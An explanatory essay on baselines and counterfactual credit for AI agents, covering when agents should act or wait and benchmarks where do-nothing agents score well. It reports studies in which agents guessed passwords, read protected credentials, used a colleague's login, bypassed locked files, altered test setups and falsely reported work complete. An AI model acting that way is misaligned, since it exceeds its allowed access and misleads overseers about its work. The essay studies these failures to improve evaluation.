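An agent that searches files, runs programs and writes an answer may take dozens of steps, and a single score at the end can't show which of them helped. One option is to score each step, as *TRCA* (2026) does using a rubric, a written list of what good steps look like. When all the attempts in a group pass or all fail, these step scores provide most of the training signal. They can separate a tidy success from a messy one, but a step can score well without making any difference to the result.

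*Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* criticises existing step rewards because they favour steps that look like searching or checking without estimating whether those steps contributed. It proposes intervening on a step, for example by deleting or replacing it, to estimate how much it contributed to the agent's final verified success. The estimate depends on the intervention, much as a contribution depends on its baseline. If the agent can repeat a deleted search one step later, the search will seem to have contributed nothing, although the agent still needed it.

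The same comparison works between agents. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) gives each language-model agent a difference reward, calculated by removing that agent from the team. In one setup, a "thinker" writes preparatory work for a "solver", and the method sets the thinker's credit by comparing what the pair achieves with what the solver achieves alone. The solo run does not depend on what the thinker has just written, so, like the thermometer, it doesn't bias the training.

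Lin, Wu and colleagues measured what such a comparison can gain in practice. In *TRACER* (2026), they worked with an agent that answers business questions at a large e-commerce company, using tools such as database queries. The tools' results pile up in the agent's working text, so a separate program has to shorten them. If it cuts something the agent needs later, the agent calls the tool again, which can cost more than the cut saved. Lin and colleagues trained a small network to decide how much of each tool result to keep, and gave each decision the credit

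tokens saved by the cut − (predicted later cost with the cut − predicted later cost with that result kept in full)

in which a token is a word or fragment of one. Keeping the result in full is the shortening program's version of doing nothing. Because the comparison changes one tool result at a time, the network can learn that a permission check is safe to cut while a list of database columns is not.

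They trained on 80 questions and tested on 40 others, with three ways of shortening text.

| How the program shortens text | Tokens saved with a fixed rule for each type of tool | Tokens saved with TRACER | Correct answers, fixed rule | Correct answers, TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting it off | 16% | 31% | 76% | 77% |
| Summarising it | 28% | 46% | 79% | 81% |
| Dropping the least informative clauses | 11% | 29% | 70% | 75% |

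The savings are relative to keeping everything. The counterfactual credit accounts for only part of them, because the method also penalizes repeated tool calls directly. During training, a second network predicted what would have happened in each comparison, so the agent didn't have to be rerun. On new episodes, that network's ranking of which tools the agent would call again had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual ranking. Lin and colleagues kept the agent itself fixed and trained only the network that decides what the agent remembers.

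## Deciding whether to act, wait or leave things alone

Training can teach an agent the average value of shovelling snow, but the agent still has to decide whether to shovel on a given afternoon. Leaving the snow alone takes no effort, and the driveway usually clears anyway. Control engineers have a precise version of this idea.

### Paying only for the departure

Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, starts from the *passive dynamics*, the probabilities with which the world moves from one state to the next when the agent exerts no control. His agent doesn't pick from a list of actions. It chooses a new set of probabilities directly, and pays for how far they differ from the passive ones:

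cost in state x = q(x) + Σ u(x′ | x) · log[ u(x′ | x) / p(x′ | x) ]

Here q(x) is the penalty for being in state x, p(x′ | x) is the passive probability that x′ comes next, and u(x′ | x) is the probability the agent chooses instead. The sum is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the agent follows the passive dynamics.

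In Todorov's simplest example, an agent can bias a fair coin. It receives a penalty of 1 for heads and none for tails, plus a penalty for changing the odds. The agent could force tails every time, but the best bias leaves heads with a probability of 0.27, because a stronger bias would increase the second penalty by more than it reduced the first. By the same measure, raising the probability of a clear driveway from 0.80 to 0.98 carries a penalty of 0.15. On a cold day, when the snow would melt with probability 0.10, reaching 0.98 carries a penalty of 2.16, about 14 times as much. An agent penalized in this way therefore prefers routes that rely mostly on what would happen anyway.

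The formula fits shovelling only loosely. Small departures from the passive dynamics carry almost no penalty, so Todorov's agent makes one unless every possible next state is equally good. Shovelling carries a penalty of 2 however little it changes the odds, so leaving the snow alone can be the best choice. Todorov also forbids the agent to bring about anything with a passive probability of zero, so if the snow were certain to stay, his agent couldn't clear it at all.

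Following the passive dynamics takes no effort, but the agent still incurs q for the states it passes through. Another of his examples is a machine that tends to deteriorate without repairs and costs more to run as its condition worsens. Neglecting it saves on repairs but can cost more in the end.

Walking robots can save a lot of energy by using their passive dynamics, the way their bodies move without motors. Some jointed toys walk down a gentle slope with no motor. *Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes three robots that add a little power to such designs so that they can walk on level ground. The Cornell University robot's motors are off while a leg swings forward. When that foot is about to land, a spring in the other ankle pushes off and replaces the energy lost in the impact.

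Engineers measure how much energy walking takes by dividing the energy used by weight times distance. For comparison, *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys*, an earlier draft by Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2004), estimated this figure for a person and for Honda's Asimo, a robot that controls all its joints all the time.

| Walker | Total energy cost | Mechanical work only |
|---|---|---|
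| Person | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Cornell robot | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Delft robot | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| MIT robot | 10.5 | not given |
| Asimo | 3.2 | about 1.6 |

The Cornell robot walks as efficiently as a person, and Asimo needs about 16 times as much energy. Scientific American gave the ratio as about ten. The figure of 3.2 for Asimo's energy use is an estimate from its battery capacity, weight and speed. The other two passive designs are less efficient than Asimo, because the Delft robot wastes most of its energy reducing the pressure of its gas supply and the MIT robot carries a powerful computer on a light body. Mechanical work is a fairer test of the principle, and by that measure the Delft robot is close to the Cornell one.

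The Cornell robot was more efficient than Asimo but could do less. It could only walk forward, while Asimo could turn, climb stairs and avoid obstacles. Even at its best, the Cornell robot succeeded in only about 30 per cent of attempts. Most failures happened because the person launching it had not given it quite the right starting motion. A machine that relies on the default course saves effort, but it can do little when that course goes wrong.

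### Dropping a goal that someone else has met

An agent that waits for the sun to clear the driveway also has to know when to give up its goal. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, tried to state the conditions exactly. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) summarises two versions of their account. A "fanatically" committed agent keeps a goal until it believes that the goal is achieved or can't be achieved. An agent with a "relativized" commitment may also drop the goal when some other specified condition holds, for example that the owner has cancelled the trip that required a clear driveway.

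Neither rule depends on who achieved the goal. An agent that finds the driveway clear stops trying to clear it, whether the sun, the neighbour or the agent itself removed the snow. This is the right way to decide what to do next, but it doesn't help assign credit. It also lets an agent stay committed to a goal without committing to a particular action. An agent that expects the snow to melt can keep the goal of a clear driveway and wait instead of shovelling.

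The rule depends on the agent's beliefs being accurate. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions with coding agents, describes a developer who asked an agent to check, item by item, that a feature was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error because the database lacked the necessary column. An agent that drops its goals based on such a check will stop too early.

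### Act, wait or watch

At noon, the driveway agent can shovel at once, for an expected value of 7.8, or leave the snow alone, for 8.0. It can also look again at four o'clock and shovel only if snow remains. Suppose the snow has gone by four with probability 0.75, and that shovelling from four gets the driveway clear by five with probability 0.9. The expected value of watching is then

0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (0.9 × 10 − 2) = 9.25

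| Plan at noon | Probability of a clear driveway at five | Expected labour | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shovel now | 0.98 | 2 | 7.8 |
| Leave it alone | 0.80 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Look at four, shovel if needed | 0.975 | 0.5 | 9.25 |

Watching is almost as reliable as shovelling at noon and takes a quarter of the labour, because the agent shovels only on afternoons when it turns out to be necessary. Looking would be worthwhile even if it carried a penalty of 1.2.

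The value of waiting depends on late action still being effective. Snow still there at four has a one in five chance of melting by five, so leaving it is worth 2. Shovelling it is worth more than that only if late shovelling works more than 40 per cent of the time. A good forecast matters less. If the other figures stay the same, waiting until four beats shovelling at noon whenever the sun has more than about a 27 per cent chance of melting the snow by then.

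High stakes favour acting early. Compared with watching, shovelling at noon raises the probability of a clear driveway by 0.005 but takes 1.5 more units of expected labour, so it is the better plan only if a clear driveway is worth more than 300 units. It might be worth that much when an ambulance is coming, but not for a delivery.

The calculation also assumes that looking changes nothing. Free information can't leave a single decision-maker worse off, since they can ignore it, but some observations are also actions. Walking onto the driveway to measure the snow may pack it into ice, and opening a message may send the writer a read receipt. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested whether language models allow for this. An agent can read some records and then travel back in time to change something, but it can't change anything it has read about. In one story, a dance needs a dragon's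 head that may not have been loaded onto the van. The agent doesn't need the information in a photo taken after the van left. If it looks at the photo and sees the head still in the hall, it can no longer go back and load it, so looking cuts its chance of success from 100 to 30 per cent.

Thirty of the stories contained a trap of this kind. Five models read the harmful record in between 4 and 72 per cent of episodes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read it in 56 per cent of episodes and succeeded in 67 per cent, while perfect play would have succeeded in 91 per cent. Adding a note under every record, warning that reading it could make some changes impossible, cut the rate at which Sonnet read the harmful record to 1 per cent. Although time-travel stories are very different from office work, designers can easily copy this remedy by marking every tool that has side effects, including those that seem only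 to check something.

### What the owner didn't say

Suppose the owner gives the instruction at nine in the morning and says "by five", but needs the driveway clear by noon because a van is coming. The probability that the snow will be gone by noon is 0.10 if the agent does nothing and 0.95 if it starts shovelling now.

| Plan at nine | Value by the letter of the request | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
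| Shovel now | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Leave it alone | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Look at four, shovel if needed | 9.25 | 0.5 |

The plan that best satisfies the request as worded is the worst at achieving the request's purpose. An agent that checks at four o'clock will usually have missed the van, and on a quarter of the days it will then shovel for nothing.

An agent can allow for an unspoken deadline without knowing whether there is one. If it can't ask, it should shovel at nine whenever it thinks the chance of a noon deadline is above about 17 per cent. If it can ask, the answer is worth about 1.2 at that level of doubt, which is more than half the labour of shovelling. When the agent is nearly certain either way, the answer is worth much less, and asking would be a nuisance to the owner.

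The deadline is one of several things people commonly leave out of a request.

| What goes unsaid | On the driveway | In software |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The van comes at noon | The fix has to be in before tonight's release |
| Reliability | An 80 per cent chance isn't good enough | A test that usually passes isn't good enough |
| Method | Don't push the snow against the neighbour's gate | Don't disable the test that fails |
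| Being told | Say so at noon if you don't mean to shovel | Say so if the bug was already gone |

An agent can easily misjudge how reliable the outcome needs to be if it overlooks the evidence in the request. An owner who has seen the mild forecast and still asks for the driveway to be clear probably wants better odds than the sun offers, but one who hasn't seen it may be happy to save the labour.

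One could build such assumptions into the baseline by comparing what happened with what the principal expected the agent to do. This idea came up in an online discussion of side-effect penalties, with traffic as the example. As with the car on the winding road, if the baseline is doing nothing, other drivers have an enormous effect on you just by staying awake at the wheel. If the baseline is what you expected of them, only a driver who falls asleep has a large effect. Krakovna suggested comparing instead with a driver who never left the garage. The reply was that the roads would then be empty by default, so every other car would count as slowing you down.

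Krakovna replied more broadly that an expectation is also a counterfactual, because someone has to model how things would have gone if everything had unfolded as expected. The expectation also has to come from a person, who may find it hard to state or may have expected two incompatible things. The proposer agreed that there was no clear way to turn the idea into code, and had meant it to describe what people see as an effect rather than to serve as a penalty for training.

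An agent can use the default course to decide whether to shovel, but the owner's expectation is still useful for deciding whether to send a message. An agent that stays indoors contributes 0 compared with doing nothing. If the owner expected it to shovel, then compared with that expectation it saves 2 units of labour and gives up 1.8 in expected value, a gain of 0.2. The owner may well be glad of the gain, but will be surprised that the agent didn't shovel, and could have phoned the neighbour if the agent had mentioned its plan.

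### Bugs that somebody has already fixed

People often report software bugs that someone has already fixed. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) introduces FixedBench, a test of what agents do with such reports. It uses 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects. Each project already contains the correct fix when the agent starts, but the agent receives the bug report as if the bug were still there.

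The right response was to leave the code alone, though an agent could still edit comments, documentation and tests without penalty. In the easier of two settings, the project's history included the commit that had fixed the bug, and the agent had everything it needed to run tests. Even so, the five models made needless changes to working code in 35 to 65 per cent of cases.

Gloaguen and colleagues compared four sets of instructions on two of the models. The table shows the share of tasks on which the agent correctly left the code alone, with a margin of error of roughly 4 to 7 points.

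| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report and nothing else | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to deal with the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug first, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug first. If it is gone, say so and change nothing. Otherwise fix it | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agents to check first did not help Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. The improvement came from telling them they could stop if the check found nothing. This held even when the researchers removed the project's history and left the agents to install their own tools. Those changes cut the rates with the bare report to 50.0 and 52.5 per cent, and permission to stop raised them to 72.9 and 85.0 per cent. Permission to stop had no clear effect on how many real bugs the agents fixed. More thinking time made no significant difference.

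One might suppose that the agents edited the code because they hadn't noticed the fix. Gloaguen and colleagues had another model read through Sonnet's runs and label what it did. When Sonnet received only the bug report, it recognised that the bug was gone in 91 per cent of the runs in which it left the code alone, and in 26 per cent of those in which it made an edit. Noticing therefore goes with restraint, but it isn't enough. Under the instruction to reproduce and then fix, Sonnet noticed in 79.5 per cent of runs and held back in only 65.5 per cent, so in at least 14 runs out of every 100 it edited code it knew to be right. With permission to stop, it noticed about as often, in 81.0 per cent, and held back in 80.5 per cent. (The labels are imperfect. Measured against human labels on 50 runs, the model found three quarters of the behaviours that people had marked.)

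Many of the needless edits had little to do with the reported bug. In 87 per cent of the runs that ended in an edit, Sonnet fixed something similar instead, and in 47 per cent it made a change that didn't affect how the program behaved.

Permission to stop can lead an agent to leave a half-done job unfinished. For 150 tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues replaced the correct fix with a faulty one written by a weaker model, so that the agent still had work to do. The table shows how often each agent left the code unchanged.

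| Agent and instructions | Fully fixed code, where stopping is right | Partly fixed code, where stopping is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 65.0% | 70.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, with permission to stop | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 60.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, with permission to stop | 88.5% | 93.6% |

In every row, the agent left broken code alone at least as often as working code. The comparison is a little unfair, because the second column contains only tasks that the weaker model had failed, but a competent maintainer would leave working code alone far more often than broken code. The extra instruction made the agents more willing to stop in both cases but hardly better at telling them apart. Perhaps they took a recent patch as a sign that the job was done.

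The instruction is probably still worth using where most incoming reports are stale. On partly fixed code, it cut Sonnet's rate of successful repairs only from 8.7 to 6.0 per cent, because Sonnet rarely repaired such code even without the instruction. (Sonnet succeeded on 27.3 per cent of the same tasks without the faulty patch.) The greater danger is that the agent wrongly says the bug is gone and somebody closes the report.

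Gloaguen and colleagues blame the agents' bias towards action on training tasks that nearly always require a change. This is plausible, especially since a task that every attempt passes provides no learning signal in group-relative training. But they did not test the explanation by training a model on a different mix of tasks.

### Agents that go on too long or too far

The models in FixedBench date from early 2026 or before. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test of newer models in October. Eight models were given repair tasks with a limit of 80 steps, and each task was altered in up to twelve ways, one of which was to remove the bug. The agent was then supposed to say that the bug was absent and submit no changes, which it did in 10.7 per cent of runs. This standard is stricter than FixedBench's, since an agent that left the code alone without reporting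 that the bug was absent would fail. But some agents clearly had trouble stopping. Gemini 3.1 Pro hit the step limit in 55 per cent of the runs with no bug, against 3 per cent on ordinary tasks.

Most of the other conditions put an obstacle in the agent's way, such as a source folder that it has no permission to change. On Cohen and Levesque's account, an agent should drop a goal that it believes it can't achieve. Chen and colleagues marked the step at which each agent had seen enough to know that it couldn't succeed without outside help. The agent reached that point in 98.6 per cent of these runs, after seven or eight steps on average. It then made about 39 more tool calls, and in a third of the runs it continued until it ran out of steps.

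Some agents also tried to get past the block. Gemini 3.5 Flash guessed passwords in 16 per cent of blocked runs. Other agents tried to read protected credentials, and a few altered the test setup to run the tests against substitute code. All the unsafe requests the researchers detected in blocked runs came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. This is some reason to treat persistence as a safety problem as well as a waste of computing time.

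Giving the agents an acceptable way to stop helped, as it did in FixedBench. When Chen and colleagues added a tool for handing problems to a human, the share of blocked runs that hit the limit fell from 34.0 to 6.7 per cent, and the share in which the agent made an unsafe request after the evidence was available fell from 3.9 to 0.7 per cent. The tool also had side effects. In ten of 816 runs with a temporary fault that two retries would have cleared, the agent gave up and submitted nothing.

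The tool barely helped when the bug didn't exist, raising the rate of correct responses only from 10.7 to 11.5 per cent. The instructions described it as a way to report problems with the computing environment, which a nonexistent bug is not. Permission to stop for one reason doesn't seem to carry over to another, so a designer probably has to specify that "nothing needed doing" counts as a successful result.

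An agent can also do work that nobody requested. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, define overeagerness as surprising action beyond what a reasonable user would expect, in pursuit of the user's own goals. This is the expectation baseline in practical use. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off part of the way through, and had a second model play the user from there for up to three more exchanges. They steered each session towards three temptations:

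- The user asks only questions, such as why some code is slow, and never requests a change.
- The agent's own login fails while a colleague's valid login sits in a nearby file.
- The agent has to edit a file that turns out to be locked.

Three models went through all 300 combinations. Kimi K3 treated a question as an instruction and started changing things roughly twice as often as the next model. DeepSeek V4 Pro used the colleague's login most often, though no model did so in more than 6% of sessions. GPT-5.6 Terra bypassed the locked file most often. After Lim and Neo added a written rule against bypassing file protections, Terra and DeepSeek stopped entirely, but Kimi K3 still did it sometimes.

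On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 10 (worst), the three models averaged between 1.4 and 1.5, and about seven in ten sessions scored 1. Questions are also hard to judge. An owner who asks "Why is there still snow on the driveway?" may want an explanation or may be telling the agent to clear it. If the action is easy to undo, a wrong guess does little damage. Otherwise, the agent should answer the question and offer to do the work.

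### A procedure, and three ways to report

An agent facing an outcome that may need no help can work through five steps.

1. *Check the present state.* Look at the driveway, or try to reproduce the bug, before changing anything. Use a method that leaves things as they were, and check the whole job, since a partial fix can look like a complete one.
2. *Forecast the default course.* Estimate how likely the outcome is without help, and by what time. Estimate too how well late action would work, because that decides whether waiting is safe.
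3. *Ask if the purpose or the stakes are unclear.* A question is worthwhile when the answer could change the plan. If nobody replies in time, choose the plan that does best across the likely answers.
4. *Act, or keep watch.* An agent that waits should fix a time to look again, early enough for action to work, and tell the principal that it is waiting. If only outside help will do, it should hand the problem over.
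5. *Report what happened.* Say whether the outcome holds, and separately what the agent did about it.

If the outcome holds, the last step has three possible answers. The principal most needs to know which one applies, and an agent that writes "done" for all three hides that.

| Report | When it is true | What to attach |
|---|---|---|
| "Already done" | The outcome held when the agent first looked | The check and its result, and the earlier fix if the agent can find it |
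| "Happened without me" | The outcome did not hold at first, and came about while the agent waited | The times of both checks, and the likely cause |
| "I did it" | The agent's own work produced the outcome | What it changed, how it tested the result, and the forecast for doing nothing |

The forecast belongs in the third report because an agent can truthfully say that it cleared the snow from a driveway even if the sun would have melted it by five that afternoon. Unfinished work needs its own report. Agents seem better at describing obstacles than at describing their own work. In the handover notes that Chen and colleagues collected, nearly every agent named what was blocking it and what help it needed, but 36 per cent of the notes left out some of what the agent had already changed or tested.

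Each report calls for a different response. If the agent reports "already done", the owner can find out why the request was sent, and a software team can close the duplicate. If it reports "I did it", the owner can inspect the work. "Happened without me" leaves no work to inspect, but after a season the owner can compare those reports with the afternoons when the agent waited and then had to shovel, and roughly estimate how often the sun melts enough snow on the days the agent chooses to wait.

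## Checking a claim of success against a run that does nothing

When an agent reports "I did it" and gives its own forecast of what would have happened if it hadn't acted, it makes two claims, and someone else should check both. They can test the forecast with a *do-nothing run*, a test run in which the agent takes no action.

### How to run the comparison

1. Start from the state in which the agent started, and use the same deadline and the same test of success.
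2. Remove only the agent. Leave customers, timers and other programs running, because they belong to the default course.
3. If chance plays any part, repeat the runs with the agent and the runs without it.
4. Compare the results task by task. Credit the agent where it passes and the do-nothing run fails, and charge it where the do-nothing run passes and the agent fails.
5. Where both pass, read the log of what the agent looked at before giving it any credit.

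An owner can easily do too few runs. If the sun fails to clear the driveway on one afternoon in five, five do-nothing runs will all end with a clear driveway about one time in three. To tell a 98 per cent rate of clear driveways from an 80 per cent rate with the confidence used for training, an owner needs roughly 22 afternoons with the agent working and 22 with it indoors.

Software agents also vary from run to run. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, ran agents on scientific tasks in hundreds of configurations, five times each. In 42 per cent of the configurations, the agent finished some runs but not others. They concluded that a reliable comparison takes about five runs of each configuration.

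Removing only the agent can be difficult, because the software around a language model often does part of the job. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined their own data-collection test, in which an agent has to fetch pages of trade records from an unreliable service. Two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100. A script with no language model scored 96.8, because the surrounding program retried failed requests, dropped duplicates and submitted the result by itself. The scoring was also so lax that an empty file with orderly documentation got 0.648 out of 1. When the researchers gave those jobs to the models and compared the submissions with the true records, the scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974. A judge who had switched off the whole system, rather than the model alone, would have credited the model with the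 program's work.

### An idle agent that passes 38 per cent

The best-known failure of this kind is in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that the company Sierra launched in 2024. A language model plays an airline or retail customer, and the agent must follow the company's rules while reading and changing a database of orders. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned immediately without doing anything. It passed 6 per cent of the retail tasks and 38 per cent of the airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, had passed 35 per cent of the airline tasks.

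This happens because τ-bench scores the final state of the database. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the booking and refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, as does an agent that does nothing. Some tasks also require particular words in the agent's replies, but many of the refusal tasks don't.

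Zhang, Motaali and colleagues checked the retail tasks again in September 2026 and found that an empty run passed 5 of 115, slightly fewer than Zhu's 6 per cent implies. They also tested the scorer on recorded runs. It gave a correct run full marks, and gave the same run zero after they corrupted one database entry or one required answer. So the scorer works well on tasks that require a change, but an empty run can pass tasks that require none.

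Later versions still have this problem. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer can also use tools, so a fair do-nothing run there must let the customer act. τ³-Bench came out in March 2026 with corrections that Sierra had adopted from users of the earlier versions. But in *Veritas* (November 2026), Zhang, Bai and colleagues still found 24 airline tasks whose reference solution leaves the database unchanged, and an idle agent got full marks on 23 of them. They call the benchmark τ²-bench, but they probably audited the corrected version, because their audit includes banking tasks that the original τ²-Bench did not have.

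According to *Divergent Paths* (2026), the official airline set has 50 tasks, so an idle agent would now pass about 46 per cent of them. Better answer keys may partly explain the rise. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) corrected many of τ-bench's keys. One had required the agent to send a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, though the rules allow that only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. This customer wanted neither, so the corrected key has the agent look up the customer's details and send nothing. The correction is right, and it creates one more task that an idle agent can pass.

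Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench offers a cleaned set of 26 airline tasks. The curators dropped tasks with wrong answer keys, contradictory rules or unclear instructions. But a task in which the agent should refuse the request can have none of these faults and still give credit to an agent that does nothing.

The newer scorer could do better, because it can check whether the agent made expected tool calls and have a language model judge statements about the agent's conduct. But expected calls don't count towards the score in the 24 tasks, and the judged statements don't count in any task.

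Doing nothing scores lower on other benchmarks. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tried an empty patch on 140 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, and it failed every time on 138 of them. They discarded the other two because verdicts changed between repeats. Doing nothing also failed every time on 72 command-line tasks from two benchmarks. But a judge can't assume that doing nothing will score zero. Of the ten benchmarks Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA had reported a score for any trivial agent, which was a search engine.

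A scorer that fails an agent that does nothing may still accept work that is incomplete or slightly wrong. On another 33 of the airline and banking tasks, the τ²-bench scorer rejected a run that did nothing but accepted at least one run with a step missing or one value slightly wrong. On average, it rejected 53 per cent of these flawed runs on those tasks. A judge should therefore try at least a do-nothing run, and a deliberately incomplete run is a sensible second test.

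### Correcting the score

If a benchmark publishes only an overall score, a judge can still make a rough correction. With S for the agent's score and B for the score of the do-nothing run,

corrected score = (S − B) / (1 − B)

The adjusted score is the agent's gain over doing nothing, divided by the largest gain possible. An agent that scores 60 per cent where doing nothing scores 38 gets 0.22 / 0.62, or about 35 per cent. The GPT-4o agent's raw score of 35 per cent becomes about −5 per cent, because doing nothing scores higher. Shovelling every mild afternoon gets 0.18 / 0.20, or 90 per cent, because the agent clears nine in ten of the driveways the sun would have left snowy.

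Shovelling every time loses the owner money even with a corrected score of 90 per cent, so a high corrected score is not enough reason to use the agent. That decision depends on S − B and the cost of the work. The corrected score is better suited to comparing agents across tests with different floors.

Subtracting the tasks an idle agent passes from both an agent's passes and the total number of tasks can hide large differences between agents. The resulting score equals the agent's pass rate on the tasks that need action only if the agent passes every task the idle agent passes. For example, if an idle agent passes 19 of 50 airline tasks, two agents that each pass 30 both score 11 out of 31. One could pass all 19 of the tasks the idle agent passes and 11 of the 31 that need action, while the other could pass 9 of the 19 and 21 of the 31.

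| | Passed, of the 19 that idleness passes | Passed, of the other 31 | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious agent | 19 | 11 | 60% | 35% |
| Hasty agent | 12 | 18 | 60% | 35% |

The hasty agent succeeds on 58 per cent of the tasks that need action, but it also acts on seven tasks that need none, for example by changing a ticket against the rules. The cautious agent never makes that mistake, but it completes only about a third of the tasks that need action. An airline choosing between them would want to know this difference, and only the task-by-task comparison shows it.

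The correction formula would divide by zero on FixedBench's tasks with bugs already fixed, because an idle agent would score 100 per cent on them.

### Telling restraint from idleness

Subtracting the do-nothing run's score unfairly denies an agent credit for passing a refusal task, even when it worked out that it should refuse. Suppose a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the airline's rules forbid. One agent looks up the booking, sees the fare class and explains why it can't make the change. Another never replies. Both leave the database in the same state, so telling them apart requires a record of what each agent looked at.

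The judge should take the record of what the agent did from the system that runs the tools, not from the agent's own account. Zhang, Bai and colleagues note that an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it, so their verifiers ignore the agent's statements about anything the database can settle. A refusal leaves the database unchanged, so the next best evidence is the log of tool calls.

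Scores based on the final state give almost no weight to that evidence. Cuadron and colleagues compared agents' runs on τ-bench with reference solutions, counting steps that change the database separately from steps that only read it. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra mismatch in the number of changing steps cut the odds of success by 96 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for reading steps. This is partly to be expected because the scorer compares databases, so an agent that skips the lookup loses no points if it happens to leave the database unchanged when no change was needed.

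Even a lookup is imperfect proof, since an agent might read the booking and refuse for the wrong reason. A stronger test pairs each refusal task with one that is identical except that the ticket can be changed. An agent that does nothing, or refuses everyone, passes the first and fails the second. If the judge gives credit only for passing both, the idle agent's score on refusal tasks falls to zero, while the agent that checks the fare class keeps its credit.

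A correct refusal always contributes zero when compared with a run that does nothing, however carefully the agent decided to refuse. A judge who wants to measure restraint should therefore also run an agent that does whatever the customer asks, because that comparison shows the forbidden change the refusal prevented.

### Benchmarks that subtract a trivial score

Some benchmarks of 2026 build the correction into their scoring. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, give an agent millions of similar items to process on a small budget, so it has to build a cheap tool instead of reading each item itself. They score it by

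(s − b) / (a − b)

where s is the agent's result, a is the result of a perfect set of answers, and b is the result of fallback answers that ignore the items. Any answer the agent fails to deliver is replaced by a fallback, so an agent that delivers nothing scores 0.

In one task, the agent rates how likely each document is to have been written by a language model. The score is the chance that a machine-written document gets a higher rating than a human-written one, and rating every document the same scores 0.5. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.500, which is 0 after correcting for that baseline, and its runs cost $11.65 on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.822, or 0.64 after the correction.

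Wiedmann and colleagues use the same formula with a different floor. In one of their tasks, an agent has to estimate the distances of galaxies from images, using a specialist model that astronomers have published. The agent scores 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for giving every galaxy the average distance, and below 0 for anything worse than that.

| | Score |
|---|---|
| The specialist model, used correctly | 0.753 |
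| The average for every galaxy | 0 |
| The agent, averaged over the runs it finished | −0.109 |
| The agent's language model, answering alone | −2.701 |

The agent closed 75 per cent of the gap between the language model alone and the specialist, but it scored about −14 per cent when the baseline was the trivial answer. The tools helped the language model a great deal, yet an astronomer would have done better, on average, with the trivial answer than with the agent's. Wiedmann and colleagues guard against misreading the 75 per cent figure by also recording whether each run beat the trivial score by a set margin, which 54 per cent of finished runs on this task did not.

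### Carbon credits

Carbon markets have paid out large sums based on the same comparison. A carbon credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. A company can buy credits to offset its own emissions. If the reduction would have happened without the money, the purchase doesn't offset anything the company emits. So every project needs a baseline, an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project.

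Probst and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects with 51 studies of similar measures that earned no credits. The projects had received credits for almost a billion tonnes of emissions, about a fifth of all credits issued until then. Probst and colleagues estimated that less than 16 per cent of these credits represented real reductions.

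| Kind of project | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF₆, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Cleaner cooking stoves | 11% |
| Wind power | no significant reduction |
| Better forest management | no significant reduction |

At that average, a company that emits 100 tonnes and buys 100 credits has offset less than 16 tonnes. Wind power is most like the driveway, because a wind farm also earns money by selling electricity, and investors may well build it without the credits. The estimate covers only a fifth of the market, and the rest could be better or worse.

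HFC-23 has the best figure in the table, but giving credits for destroying it also led to one of the worst abuses. The gas is a by-product of making a refrigerant, and it warms the climate more than ten thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Destroying it is cheap, so the credits could be worth far more than the cost of the work. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF₆ abatement projects in Russia*, studied plants that earned credits under a scheme of the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997. They found that every project that destroyed HFC-23 or SF₆ raised its output of waste gas to unprecedented levels once it could earn more credits by producing more gas.

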